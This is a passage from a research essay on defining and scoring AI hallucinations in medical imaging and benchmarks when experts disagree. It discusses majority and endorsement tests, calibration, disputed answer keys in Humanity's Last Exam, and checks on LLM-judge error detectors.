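The majority test is easy to apply, and when experts make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. The test fails when a qualified minority has a reasonable case. At least one of the eight pathologists in the melanoma study dissented on 46.5% of the lesions. Under the test, most of those dissenting diagnoses would count as hallucinations if a model wrote them, though hardly anyone would say the pathologists were hallucinating. The verdict can also depend on who is on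 the panel. If 40% of all radiologists favour a reading, it will have a majority on about 35% of randomly chosen panels of three.

Philosophers have studied the related question of how people should respond when an epistemic peer, someone just as capable as they are, disagrees with them. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. Christensen argues that if the two have been equally reliable in the past, each should become much less confident in their own answer. Neither can dismiss the other's arithmetic just because it gave a different result.

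Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls this the equal weight view and argues that rejecting it leads to an absurd result. Suppose two equally good radiologists disagree about 100 scans, and one sides with their own reading every time. That radiologist could conclude, without checking any of the scans, that the colleague had made most of the mistakes and was therefore the worse reader.

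The equal weight view supports the majority test less than it might seem to. Under this view, if one radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 80% and a peer puts it at 20%, both should move to about 50%. Their disagreement makes confidence in either diagnosis hard to justify, which is what the certainty test measures, but it does not make either diagnosis false.

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the X-ray and the patient's history support a 20% chance of pneumonia, so the radiologist who said 20% judged the evidence correctly and the one who said 80% did not. Splitting the difference moves the first radiologist away from what the evidence supports, and makes the second one's new opinion reasonable partly because of the earlier mistake. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence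 View, counts both the original evidence and the fact that peers disagree about it, so a count of opinions is some evidence about an X-ray but cannot replace the X-ray itself.

Another objection is that the equal weight view undermines itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that since some philosophers reject the view, anyone who holds it should become less confident in it. The objection matters less for scoring models, because a hospital can adopt a majority rule for convenience without believing it is the correct theory of disagreement.

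Kelly's advice is hard to follow for an engineer who cannot read an X-ray. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He suggests looking at each side's arguments, how many other experts agree, what other authorities think of the competing experts, and those experts' possible biases and track records. Extra supporters add little evidence if they have only adopted a leader's opinion, like the two readers who learned the same bad habit from one teacher. Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best guide, and an engineer could examine a model's record in the same way.

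### The endorsement test

The endorsement test protects minority opinions. If one qualified gastroenterologist reads the flat, pale polyp as serrated, a model that gives the same answer is not hallucinating. Inventions such as the extra loops of bowel in the sharpened CT scan still count as hallucinations, because no radiologist would defend them after seeing the full measurements.

However, the result depends on how many experts someone asks. If 2% of radiologists would endorse a reading, a panel of five will include none of them about 90% of the time, while a panel of 100 will include at least one about 87% of the time.

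The test also fails when a model is right before any expert is. Suppose a model reports a tumour because of a faint texture that no radiologist recognises, and a year later a CT scan shows a tumour in the same place. The report would have counted as a hallucination under both the majority test and the endorsement test. A single success could be luck, but the neural network that found signs of knee pain not captured by the radiologists' grades suggests that models can sometimes use real information that experts overlook.

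An expert may also endorse a wrong answer because of an oversight. For example, a radiologist who missed the breast mass in the earlier experiment might have endorsed a report that there was none.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a way to separate annotators' mistakes from real differences of opinion. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first statement made the second true, made it false, or did neither. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same annotators reviewed all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

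In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the second statement false because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected this reason, presumably after noticing that the first statement gave only a minimum price. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason, so the label was an error by the first annotator's own standard but valid according to most of the others.

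The annotators gave the pairs 878 labels, counting each label once per pair. Of these, 129 failed review by the annotators who had assigned them. Much of the original variation survived, with an average of 1.5 labels left per pair. If labels had instead needed approval from at least two of the other three annotators, 236 would have failed.

Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators reviewed their own labels, and would have reached 0.69 if their peers' approval had decided which labels to keep. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing labels that other people reject leaves fewer disagreements. The annotators also read one another's reasons during the review, so they may have changed their minds to fit in. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds in a statistical model that separates an item's difficulty from lasting differences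 between annotators.

Doctors could review their reasons in the same way. The two gastroenterologists would probably both stand by their readings of the polyp, so their disagreement would count as a real difference of opinion. But a doctor can also stand by a mistake, so this kind of review removes only the errors that people recognise when they look again.

### The evidence test

The evidence test is close to a common definition of hallucination. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) defines a hallucination as a coherent output that the image or the patient's clinical context does not support. Under this definition, a model can be wrong without hallucinating. For example, it might mistake a bruised lung for pneumonia because nobody mentioned the patient's fall. A model that adds "the patient has diabetes" without evidence is hallucinating, even if the patient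 does have diabetes.

The test fails on the disputed polyp because the two gastroenterologists disagree about whether the image supports "serrated". Researchers who evaluate AI-written radiology reports often avoid this problem by comparing the model's report with a radiologist's report instead of with the image.

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. They gave each model three prompts per image: describe the findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and provide a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). They checked the answers against 12 labels that software had extracted from the radiologists' original reports. If a model mentioned a finding that was not among the positive labels, they counted it as a fabrication, unless the radiologist had described that finding as uncertain. They also counted it as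 a hallucination if the model left out a positive finding. By these rules, between 61.9% and 82.3% of each model's outputs contained a hallucination.

The prompts explain part of these high rates. The five models that write free text had rates of at least 96.5% when asked for a differential diagnosis, compared with 20.8% to 65.0% on the yes-or-no questions. A good differential diagnosis normally includes conditions that the patient turns out not to have, so a careful radiologist could also do badly on this measure.

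The reference could also be incomplete. In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Kozłowski (2026) argues this about the author's own benchmark, which used software to extract labels from radiologists' reports and models' reports, then compared them. A radiologist may leave out a visible finding or describe it vaguely, and the software may misread either report. Kozłowski therefore calls a mismatch "automated report-label discordance" instead of a hallucination.

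Kozłowski withdrew the benchmark's claim that one prompt reduced hallucinations, partly for this reason and partly because of serious technical faults. Small labeling choices had also affected the results. For one family of models, counting "uncertain" as positive changed which of two prompts appeared better.

Kozłowski's argument also applies to the automatic count in HalluCXR, which Kozłowski does not discuss. Two of the three findings that the HalluCXR models most often "fabricated" were cloudy areas in the lung and enlarged hearts, and radiologists often disagree about both. Some of the supposed fabrications may therefore be findings that another radiologist would have reported.

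Incomplete reports cannot explain all the flagged answers, though. For 153 of the X-rays, the radiologist's report contained no positive finding, yet the software flagged 89.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers about them. One third of the answers about these X-rays were differential diagnoses, but even if the software flagged all of those, it must also have flagged at least 84% of the rest. Radiologists are very unlikely to have overlooked abnormalities that often.

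*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that compares radiology reports finding by finding. Its tests include mismatches that are much harder to excuse. Merlin, a model that writes reports on abdominal CT scans, stated that the patient had had a hysterectomy in 86% of the cases where the radiologist's report described a prostate. In these cases the radiologist's report contradicts the model's claim, whereas in many other mismatches it does not mention the finding.

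Patterns across many reports can also reveal unsupported claims. The model CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung) in 57% of the scans where the radiologist had reported it and in 49% of those where the radiologist had not. Any one of these reports could be correct, but because the two rates are so close, a doctor can learn very little about a patient from them. Another model, NV-Reason-CT, reported atelectasis in 47% and 11% of the same two groups, so its reports were much more informative.

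A mismatch with the radiologist's report may also make little difference to the patient. Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 CT reports and insert errors that were all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists compared each rewritten report with the original and listed the errors. They graded 71% of the hallucinated findings as insignificant, meaning they would not change the patient's treatment or follow-up. This figure does not show how many hallucinations in ordinary AI reports are harmless, because the errors were planted and the radiologists checked them against a report instead of the scan.

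The radiologists also agreed much more closely on the number of hallucinated findings in a report than on the number of significant errors. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two people rank a set of items, was 0.82 for hallucinated findings and 0.40 for significant errors (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Experts may therefore agree that a claim is absent from the reference but disagree about whether it matters.

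### The certainty test

The certainty test allows a model to take either side of a dispute as long as it doesn't overstate its case. Overstatement matters because, according to MIT News, "possible" may lead a doctor to order further tests, while "likely" can lead to immediate treatment.

To apply the test, evaluators need to know how much certainty a word conveys and how often statements containing it are true. Radiologists are well calibrated when the two match. The usual measure of miscalibration is the average gap between stated and actual frequency. Suppose "likely" conveys 75% and "possibly" conveys 30%, but the findings are present 60% and 40% of the time. If 60 reports say "likely" and 40 say "possibly", the average gap is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 percentage points.

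In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) measured how well radiologists' words for certainty, such as "likely", matched the facts. They collected 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital, each with a matching CT report, and treated the more detailed CT scan as correct. Because "likely" means slightly different things to different people, they used a survey of radiologists to give each word a range of probabilities.

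Findings that radiologists called "likely" were present less often than the word suggests, and findings they called "possibly" present were present more often. The radiologists were often overconfident about infection and underconfident about atelectasis, though individual radiologists differed. For fluid in the lungs, the researchers' method recommended replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may".

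The CT reports were also radiologists' opinions, and a language model extracted the findings from both sets of reports, so some of the apparent miscalibration may come from errors in the reference. Doctors are more likely to order a CT scan when they are already worried about a patient, which could make "possibly" look more underconfident in this group than it would among all patients who have X-rays.

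A word's meaning can also depend on the sentence it appears in. For *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists placed "less likely" and "most likely" on a scale from 0 to 100. They were warned in the instructions that the answer might change with the context.

Hedging can be a poor guide to where experts will disagree. *CheXthought* (2026) compares about 104,000 written accounts of the reasoning behind chest X-ray readings with the original radiologists' reports. In 23.0% of the accounts, the writer was confident but disagreed with the original report, and in 22.7% the writer hedged but agreed with it. Together with the overall rate of hedging, these figures imply that confident accounts agreed with the report about 42% of the time and hedged ones about 37%. The gap may be small partly because a hedge about one finding could appear in the same account as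 a disagreement about another.

Models can be much more overconfident. In HalluCXR, a small open model, Qwen2-VL, gave a confidence of 100% for 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained a hallucination by the study's count. Calibration can also vary with the subject. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average gap was about 7 percentage points on science exam questions but 22 on questions that invite common misconceptions.

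*AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) reports on an MIT proposal to build the certainty test into medical AI systems. The software would flag a prediction that is more certain than the evidence supports, then suggest a particular test or a specialist's opinion.

A model can pass the certainty test and still be useless. If 20% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia and doctors understand "possibly" to mean about 20%, a model that writes "possibly pneumonia" on every report is calibrated even if it uses no information from the X-rays.

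### One X-ray and five sentences

Suppose a model receives a chest X-ray and a note that the patient has a fever. The X-ray shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung, and the diaphragm beneath it is slightly raised. Five radiologists study the same image and note, and none is certain of the diagnosis. Three think pneumonia is more likely because of the fever. Two favour a collapsed area of lung, which could have pulled the diaphragm up.

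The table shows whether each of five possible sentences from the model would count as a hallucination:

| Model's sentence | Majority test | Endorsement test | Evidence test | Certainty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The patch has grown since the scan in March." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "This looks more like a collapsed area than pneumonia." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "This is certainly a collapsed area." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
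| "There is a nodule behind the heart." | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| "This is probably pneumonia." | No | No | No | No |

The sentence about the March scan fails every test because the model never received an earlier scan. It would be unsupported even if the patient had been scanned in March and the patch had grown.

The two sentences about a collapsed area give the same diagnosis, and both fail the majority test. Only the certainty test distinguishes between them. The second sentence passes the endorsement and evidence tests only if we apply them to the diagnosis without the word "certainly", since none of the five radiologists would sign the whole sentence.

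"This is probably pneumonia" passes all four tests, even if a later CT scan shows a collapsed area of lung instead. The model would then be wrong about the patient, but it gave a reasonable reading of the evidence it had and allowed for the other diagnosis.

The nodule is the hardest case because none of the five radiologists can see it, but radiologists often disagree about nodules, and the model may have detected something they missed. To check, the hospital could look for 100 patients in whom only the model had reported a nodule and who later had a CT scan for some other reason. If only two of them had a nodule where the model reported one, its claims of this kind would be unsupported. If 60 did, the image probably contained evidence that the radiologists had overlooked, but the model should still have written "there is probably a nodule" instead of "there is a nodule".

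## How should a test be scored when its answer key is disputed?

A test score is the share of a model's answers that match the key. If qualified experts would have written different keys, even an excellent model's expected score is below 100%. The highest possible expected score depends on how the experts' opinions divide and whose opinion became the key.

### The highest score a model can expect

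Suppose a share p_k of experts would give answer k to a question, and the key is the answer of one expert drawn at random. A model that answers k then matches the key with probability p_k. Its best strategy is to give the commonest answer every time, because mixing in other answers can only lower the average. A model that answers like another randomly drawn expert gives answer k with probability p_k, and that answer matches the key with probability p_k, so its expected score is the sum of the squares:

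p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. Experts split 95 to 5 on 80 of them and 55 to 45 on the other 20, which are the contested items.

| Questions | Always gives the commonest answer | Answers like a random expert |
|---|---|---|
| 80 clear items | 95% | 90.5% |
| 20 contested items | 55% | 50.5% |
| All 100 | 87% | 82.5% |

Two randomly drawn experts would also agree with each other 82.5% of the time. In the study of polyp shapes, pairs of experts agreed 67.3% of the time, so an expert marked against one colleague's answers would score 67.3% on average.

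Flipping a coin would score 50% on the contested items, almost as much as the random expert. Even the best strategy gets only one more question in 20 right than coin flipping does on average, and coin flipping would score higher in nearly a third of such tests.

The ceiling changes if the key is the majority answer of a large panel. A model that always gives the most common answer then scores 100%, and a random expert scores 87%. A score of 87% could be the best possible result or an ordinary expert's result, depending on who wrote the key. These figures also assume that the model has no information about the people who wrote the key. A model trained on those people's labels could beat the ceiling without being more accurate about patients.

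### Weak and strong readers can look alike

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, tested this reasoning on 500 chest X-rays. The answer key was the majority verdict of five radiologists on each of nine findings. Three other radiologists and several AI models then read the same X-rays. If a new radiologist thinks like the first five, the expected score is the share of the five who voted with the majority, or 60% after a three-to-two split, 80% after a four-to-one split and 100% after a unanimous vote. The three radiologists came close to this prediction, averaging 63% accuracy on three-to-two splits and 95% on unanimous votes.

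The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show how contested items can hide a weak model:

| Votes for the majority answer | X-rays | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% |

The model was only five points behind the radiologists on the most contested X-rays, where the five had split three to two, but 26 points behind where all five had agreed. A test made up mostly of three-to-two splits would have made the model look almost as good as a radiologist. The choice of X-rays also affected comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared slightly better than its successor, Gemini 3, on the three-to-two splits, but Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous X-rays.

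Elangovan and colleagues also emphasise a result for enlarged hearts that is much weaker. It uses the F1 score, which measures how well a reader's positive findings match the key's:

F1 = 2 × findings in both / (reader's findings + key's findings)

Gemini 3's F1 was only two points lower than the radiologists' overall (0.66 and 0.68), but 35 points lower on the unanimous X-rays (0.35 and 0.70). But only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart according to the key, so a few mistakes could produce most of the gap. The model's accuracy was seven points lower than the radiologists' on the unanimous X-rays and six points lower overall.

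F1 can be very low for rare findings even when experts nearly always agree. Under the paper's formula, a radiologist who agrees with the majority 90% of the time has an expected F1 of only 0.15 for a finding present in 1% of patients, because false alarms among the other 99% far outnumber the true findings.

The paper's largest dataset, about 200,000 mammograms, adds less evidence than its size suggests, because the researchers simulated the doctor by drawing from the same labels that formed the answer key. The simulated doctor therefore had to score about 67% when two of three readers agreed and 100% when all three did. An AI system was 25 points less accurate than this simulated doctor where the first two readers had disagreed, and 42 points less accurate where they had agreed.

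### Scoring against many possible keys

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) recalculated models' scores under many plausible answer keys instead of grouping cases by agreement. Dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses for photographs of skin problems, choosing from 419 conditions. Earlier researchers had combined the rankings for each case into one answer. Stutz and colleagues used statistical models to draw 1,000 plausible weightings of the diagnoses for each case, and treated the top diagnosis in each draw as the correct answer.

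In one case, six dermatologists mostly listed either haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or melanoma. One AI model included haemangioma but not melanoma among its three best guesses. Those guesses contained the top diagnosis in 70% of the draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second AI model listed both conditions, and its guesses contained the top diagnosis in at least 99% of the draws under both statistical models. An answer key that named only haemangioma would have given both AI models full marks, even though the first had left out melanoma, the more dangerous possibility.

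At least a quarter of the cases had a significantly uncertain top diagnosis. Over the whole test, one model's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points depending on which key was used. A two-point lead over a competitor could therefore be due to the choice of key. But the lead might also hold across keys, because both models are scored with the same key and their scores may rise and fall together. Researchers should score both models with each key and check how often the lead remains.

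The results also depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. With less trust, the keys vary more and scores fall. Nobody knows the right amount of trust, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values. Recruiting more dermatologists would make the key more stable but wouldn't end the disagreement. If 1,000 of them split 55% to 45%, almost any similar group would produce the same top diagnosis, but 45% of dermatologists would still reject it.

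### The HealthBench grader

OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for the language model that grades HealthBench, measured against physicians' judgements. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for answers that met a criterion and one for answers that did not. Because the physicians disagree with one another, no grader could reach the maximum of 1, so 0.709 is less mediocre than it looks.

Borgohain and Mariathas found a disagreement rate of 22.5% and a pass rate of about 76%. At those rates, two physicians grading the same case would both pass the answer about 65% of the time and both fail it about 13% of the time. Using one physician's verdicts to predict the other's would give an F1 of 0.85 for passes and 0.53 for failures, or a macro F1 of about 0.69. The grader therefore predicts a physician's verdict about as well as another physician would.

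The best possible score depends on how the disagreement is distributed. An ideal grader would reach about 0.75 if physicians split evenly on 45% of cases and agree on the rest, and about 0.79 if 13% of them dissent on every case. These figures are rough because they pool all 34 criteria, but they suggest that the grader, which scored 0.709, has much less room to improve than it would if a score of 1 were possible.

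### Humanity's Last Exam

Disputed answer keys also affect tests outside medicine. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes the test and states that every question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

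The way the organisers selected questions made wrong keys more likely. They first gave each question to leading language models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the others. The filter removes 760 of the 950 questions with correct keys but keeps nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a model that answers one of those correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

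Human reviewers then had to catch the errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

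An answer key that contradicts a published paper isn't always wrong, since papers can disagree with one another. The rate also depends on how the reviewers work. For a health-focused subset, the same post quotes an expert disagreement rate of 18%, and 25% under a different procedure. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

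In *HLE-Verified*, the most thorough audit so far, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate mistakes from unresolved disputes. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They left the other 689 as uncertain, because settling them would require unusual assumptions, outside authorities, expertise the team lacked or the resolution of a dispute between experts. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation that accompanied a correct answer.

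Even a revised answer can depend on how the question is read. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target would accept the draft's words if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips calculate slightly different numbers in the two steps. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is right for the algorithm in theory. The original answer describes what might happen on a real machine, so part of the dispute is about what the question meant.

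The corrections raised every model's score. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
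| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The four models stayed in the same order, but the gap between first and last shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. All four also did better on the corrected questions than on the test as a whole. We would expect this if many faulty questions had passed the filter only because their keys were wrong. But the auditors used language models to check answers and suggest some of the repairs, which could have moved the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

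Wrong keys had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking HLE have to state their confidence, and the *Nature* paper reports that they often give incorrect answers with high confidence. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Some of its confident "hallucinations" were evidently correct answers scored as wrong because of errors in the key.

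The latest corrected version is the September 17 release of HLE-Rolling, which the Center for AI Safety updates with feedback from outside experts. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes it as a replacement for researchers to adopt as models approach the "noise ceiling" of the original. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a change in a model's score between the two versions does not reflect the corrections alone.

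### Scoring the contested items

Correcting the key helps with mistakes, but experts may still split 55 to 45 after everyone has checked their work. The simplest response is to drop the questions they disagree on. In the invented test, the best strategy would then score 95% and a random expert 90.5%, so the results would be easier to interpret. But the test would no longer measure how a model behaves when doctors are divided, and it would leave out many of the cases on which a doctor might want a second opinion. A developer could also call a question contested because its own model got it wrong. Setting the rule for dropping questions before any model takes the test would prevent this.

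Elangovan and colleagues recommend keeping all the items and reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, along with the number of cases and expert opinions behind each result. A model then gets credit for answering clear cases correctly, and its weaknesses are not obscured by contested ones. This method requires several opinions per case, and even five give only a rough estimate of how much experts agree. If 80% of all radiologists favour one answer, a group of five will split three to two about a quarter of the time. Developers can also advertise the results from whichever group of cases makes their model look best.

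Another option is to accept any answer that a reasonable share of experts gave. If the threshold is 10%, both answers to each contested item in the invented test count as correct. No model loses marks for taking the minority side, but guessing randomly between the two answers also scores 100% on those items. The method is more useful when there are many possible answers. In the skin study, it could accept both haemangioma and melanoma while rejecting hundreds of other conditions. A model could still learn to give the safest answer, such as a vague diagnosis that at least one expert always includes.

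If the model can also give several answers, it can avoid missing a correct one by listing everything, so the scoring has to penalise long lists. Stutz and colleagues tried a strict version in which a model's top two or three diagnoses had to match the experts'. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the four models changed.

Developers can also use conformal prediction, which adjusts the length of a model's list of answers so that it contains the right one a chosen share of the time. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) found that the choice of answer key affects this method too. Lists set to include the voted answer 72% of the time covered the individual experts' answers about 10% less often than intended.

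The most informative option is to ask the model for a probability and compare it with the spread of expert votes. The Brier score does this by taking the squared difference between the stated probability and each vote, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. On an item where 55% of experts say yes, the average penalties are:

- for stating 55%: 0.55 × 0.45² + 0.45 × 0.55² = 0.2475
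- for stating 50%: 0.25
- for stating 100%: 0.45

When experts are almost evenly divided, a model that claims certainty gets a large penalty, while one that answers 50% gets close to the best possible score. When 95% of experts say yes, answering 50% gets a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for answering 95%. A model therefore cannot do well by answering 50% on every item.

A model scored against experts' votes can do well by predicting the experts instead of the disease. If it detects a tumour that most radiologists miss, it would score better by predicting their votes than by reporting the tumour. Votes can also hide doubt that the experts share. If every radiologist thinks pneumonia is 60% likely, they will all vote for pneumonia. A model that states 60% receives a penalty of 0.16, and one that states 100% receives none. Asking the radiologists for probabilities instead of votes would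 fix the second problem but not the first.

Developers can also use the Brier score in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by researchers at MIT, reports that adding it to the usual reward for correct answers improved both accuracy and calibration. The method still needs a key, because it compares the model's confidence with a right-or-wrong mark. If the key comes from one expert, a well-calibrated model's confidence will reflect how likely that expert is to agree with its answer.

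### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Most tests, including HLE, give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the probability of matching the key is p, the expected score for answering is

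p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3).

On a contested item from the invented test, the most common answer has an expected score of 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.8, so the model should abstain. On a clear item, it has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8. A model that answers all 100 questions can expect 64 − 16 = 48 points, while one that abstains on the contested items can expect 64. If the threshold were 0.5 and the experts' opinions stayed the same, a wrong answer would lose only 1 point. The most common answer to a contested item would then have an expected score of 0.1, so the model should give it.

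The rule discourages bluffing, and evaluators can check whether a model follows it by comparing its answers at different thresholds. But when experts are split 55 to 45, an answer that reports the split could be more useful to a doctor than "I don't know", and the rule has no category for that answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking questions are also ways to express uncertainty.

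A high threshold also requires a very reliable key. For t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. Suppose 16% of the key's answers are wrong, as in the audit of HLE's physics questions, and a model can answer every question correctly but cannot identify the errors in the key. Its expected score for each answer is 0.84 − 0.16 × 9 = −0.6, so it would score higher by abstaining on the whole test.

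## How can an error detector be checked when the annotators disagree?

A faulty answer key can also distort tests of error detectors, which are programs that read another model's output and flag statements that appear to be false. Many detectors are LLM judges. Developers usually compare a detector's flags with labels from human annotators and report precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that the annotators also labelled as errors, and recall is the share of the errors the annotators labelled that the detector flagged. If the detector flags a real error that the annotators missed, the flag counts as a false alarm and lowers precision.

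### Errors in medical chatbot answers

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how much such oversights matter. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions that a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis or children's infections, and split each answer into passages at the line breaks. They had prompted the chatbot to insert a factual error into each of 140 of these answers.

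The first annotators were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. At least two of them read each of 1,741 passages that made a claim. They disagreed about whether 402 of these passages contained an error, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15. They agreed on the other 1,339, but labelled only six of those as errors.

The researchers then had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, look for errors as an LLM judge. They sent 834 passages for further review:

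| Reason for the review | Passages |
|---|---|
| The annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only the LLM judge reported an error | 389 |
| Nobody found the error that the chatbot should have inserted | 35 |
| The annotators reported an error and the LLM judge did not | 8 |

A group of 21 general practitioners and a group of 156 fact-checkers each reviewed all 834 passages. The doctors relied on what they already knew, while the fact-checkers had to look for evidence in trusted sources. Both groups also read the comments that the annotators and the LLM judge had written about each passage. The doctors found errors in 83% of the passages and the fact-checkers in 71%.

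The annotators had missed most of these errors. In 70% of comparisons between an annotator and a doctor, the doctor reported an error and the annotator did not. The reverse happened in only 3%. But about half of the passages were under review because the annotators had found nothing wrong with them, so the 70% overstates how often annotators miss errors in general. The LLM judge also passed about 170 passages in which the doctors reported an error, and at least one annotator had flagged most of those.

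The reviewers often disagreed. Two doctors read each of 114 passages and agreed on 81% of them, but their alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05. They called so many passages errors that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. At least one doctor cleared 24 of the passages, but both doctors cleared only two. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 passages.

Doctors and fact-checkers also used different evidence. One chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of this and ruled it a fabrication. A doctor considered these symptoms a possible complication for some people and found no error.

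Reviewers can even agree on the label while disagreeing about the facts. Another chatbot wrote that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calorie intake. The fact-checker found a hospital leaflet that gave a figure of 30–50% extra for many teenagers, and marked the passage as an error. The doctor also marked it as an error, which the data record as agreement, but did so because of other mistakes in the passage and commented that many children do need two to three times the usual calories.

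### One detector, three references

Cecil and Freedman scored the LLM judge against three sets of labels. The first included only the passages on which the annotators were unanimous. The other two added the doctors' or the fact-checkers' verdicts, leaving out passages on which those reviewers disagreed:

| Reference | Passages | Judge's precision | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous annotators | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
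| Annotators and doctors | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| Annotators and fact-checkers | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

A developer going by the first row would probably abandon the judge, since 98% of its flags look like false alarms. The other rows suggest that most of its flags were correct. The 83% recall means little because it is based on only six errors, of which the judge found five.

The 90% precision also calls for caution, partly because of how the researchers questioned the doctors. If a doctor saw no error at first, or felt unable to judge without research, the researchers asked for a new verdict "assuming the comments are correct". The doctors reported an error in 65% of their first verdicts and in another 20% after this question, so nearly a quarter of their error verdicts came after they had been asked to assume the earlier comments were correct.

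Some comments did help. One doctor had accepted a passage that listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools. After reading the LLM judge's comment that the disease is limited to the colon and does not usually cause them, the doctor admitted the mistake. But Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive comment could also change a verdict when the comment is wrong.

The instructions also differed. The researchers told the annotators they did not need to check references, but told the doctors that an incorrect or non-existent publication could count as a minor error. Comments about citations appeared on 21% of the passages the doctors judged wrong. Some of the errors the annotators "missed" may therefore be ones they were not asked to find.

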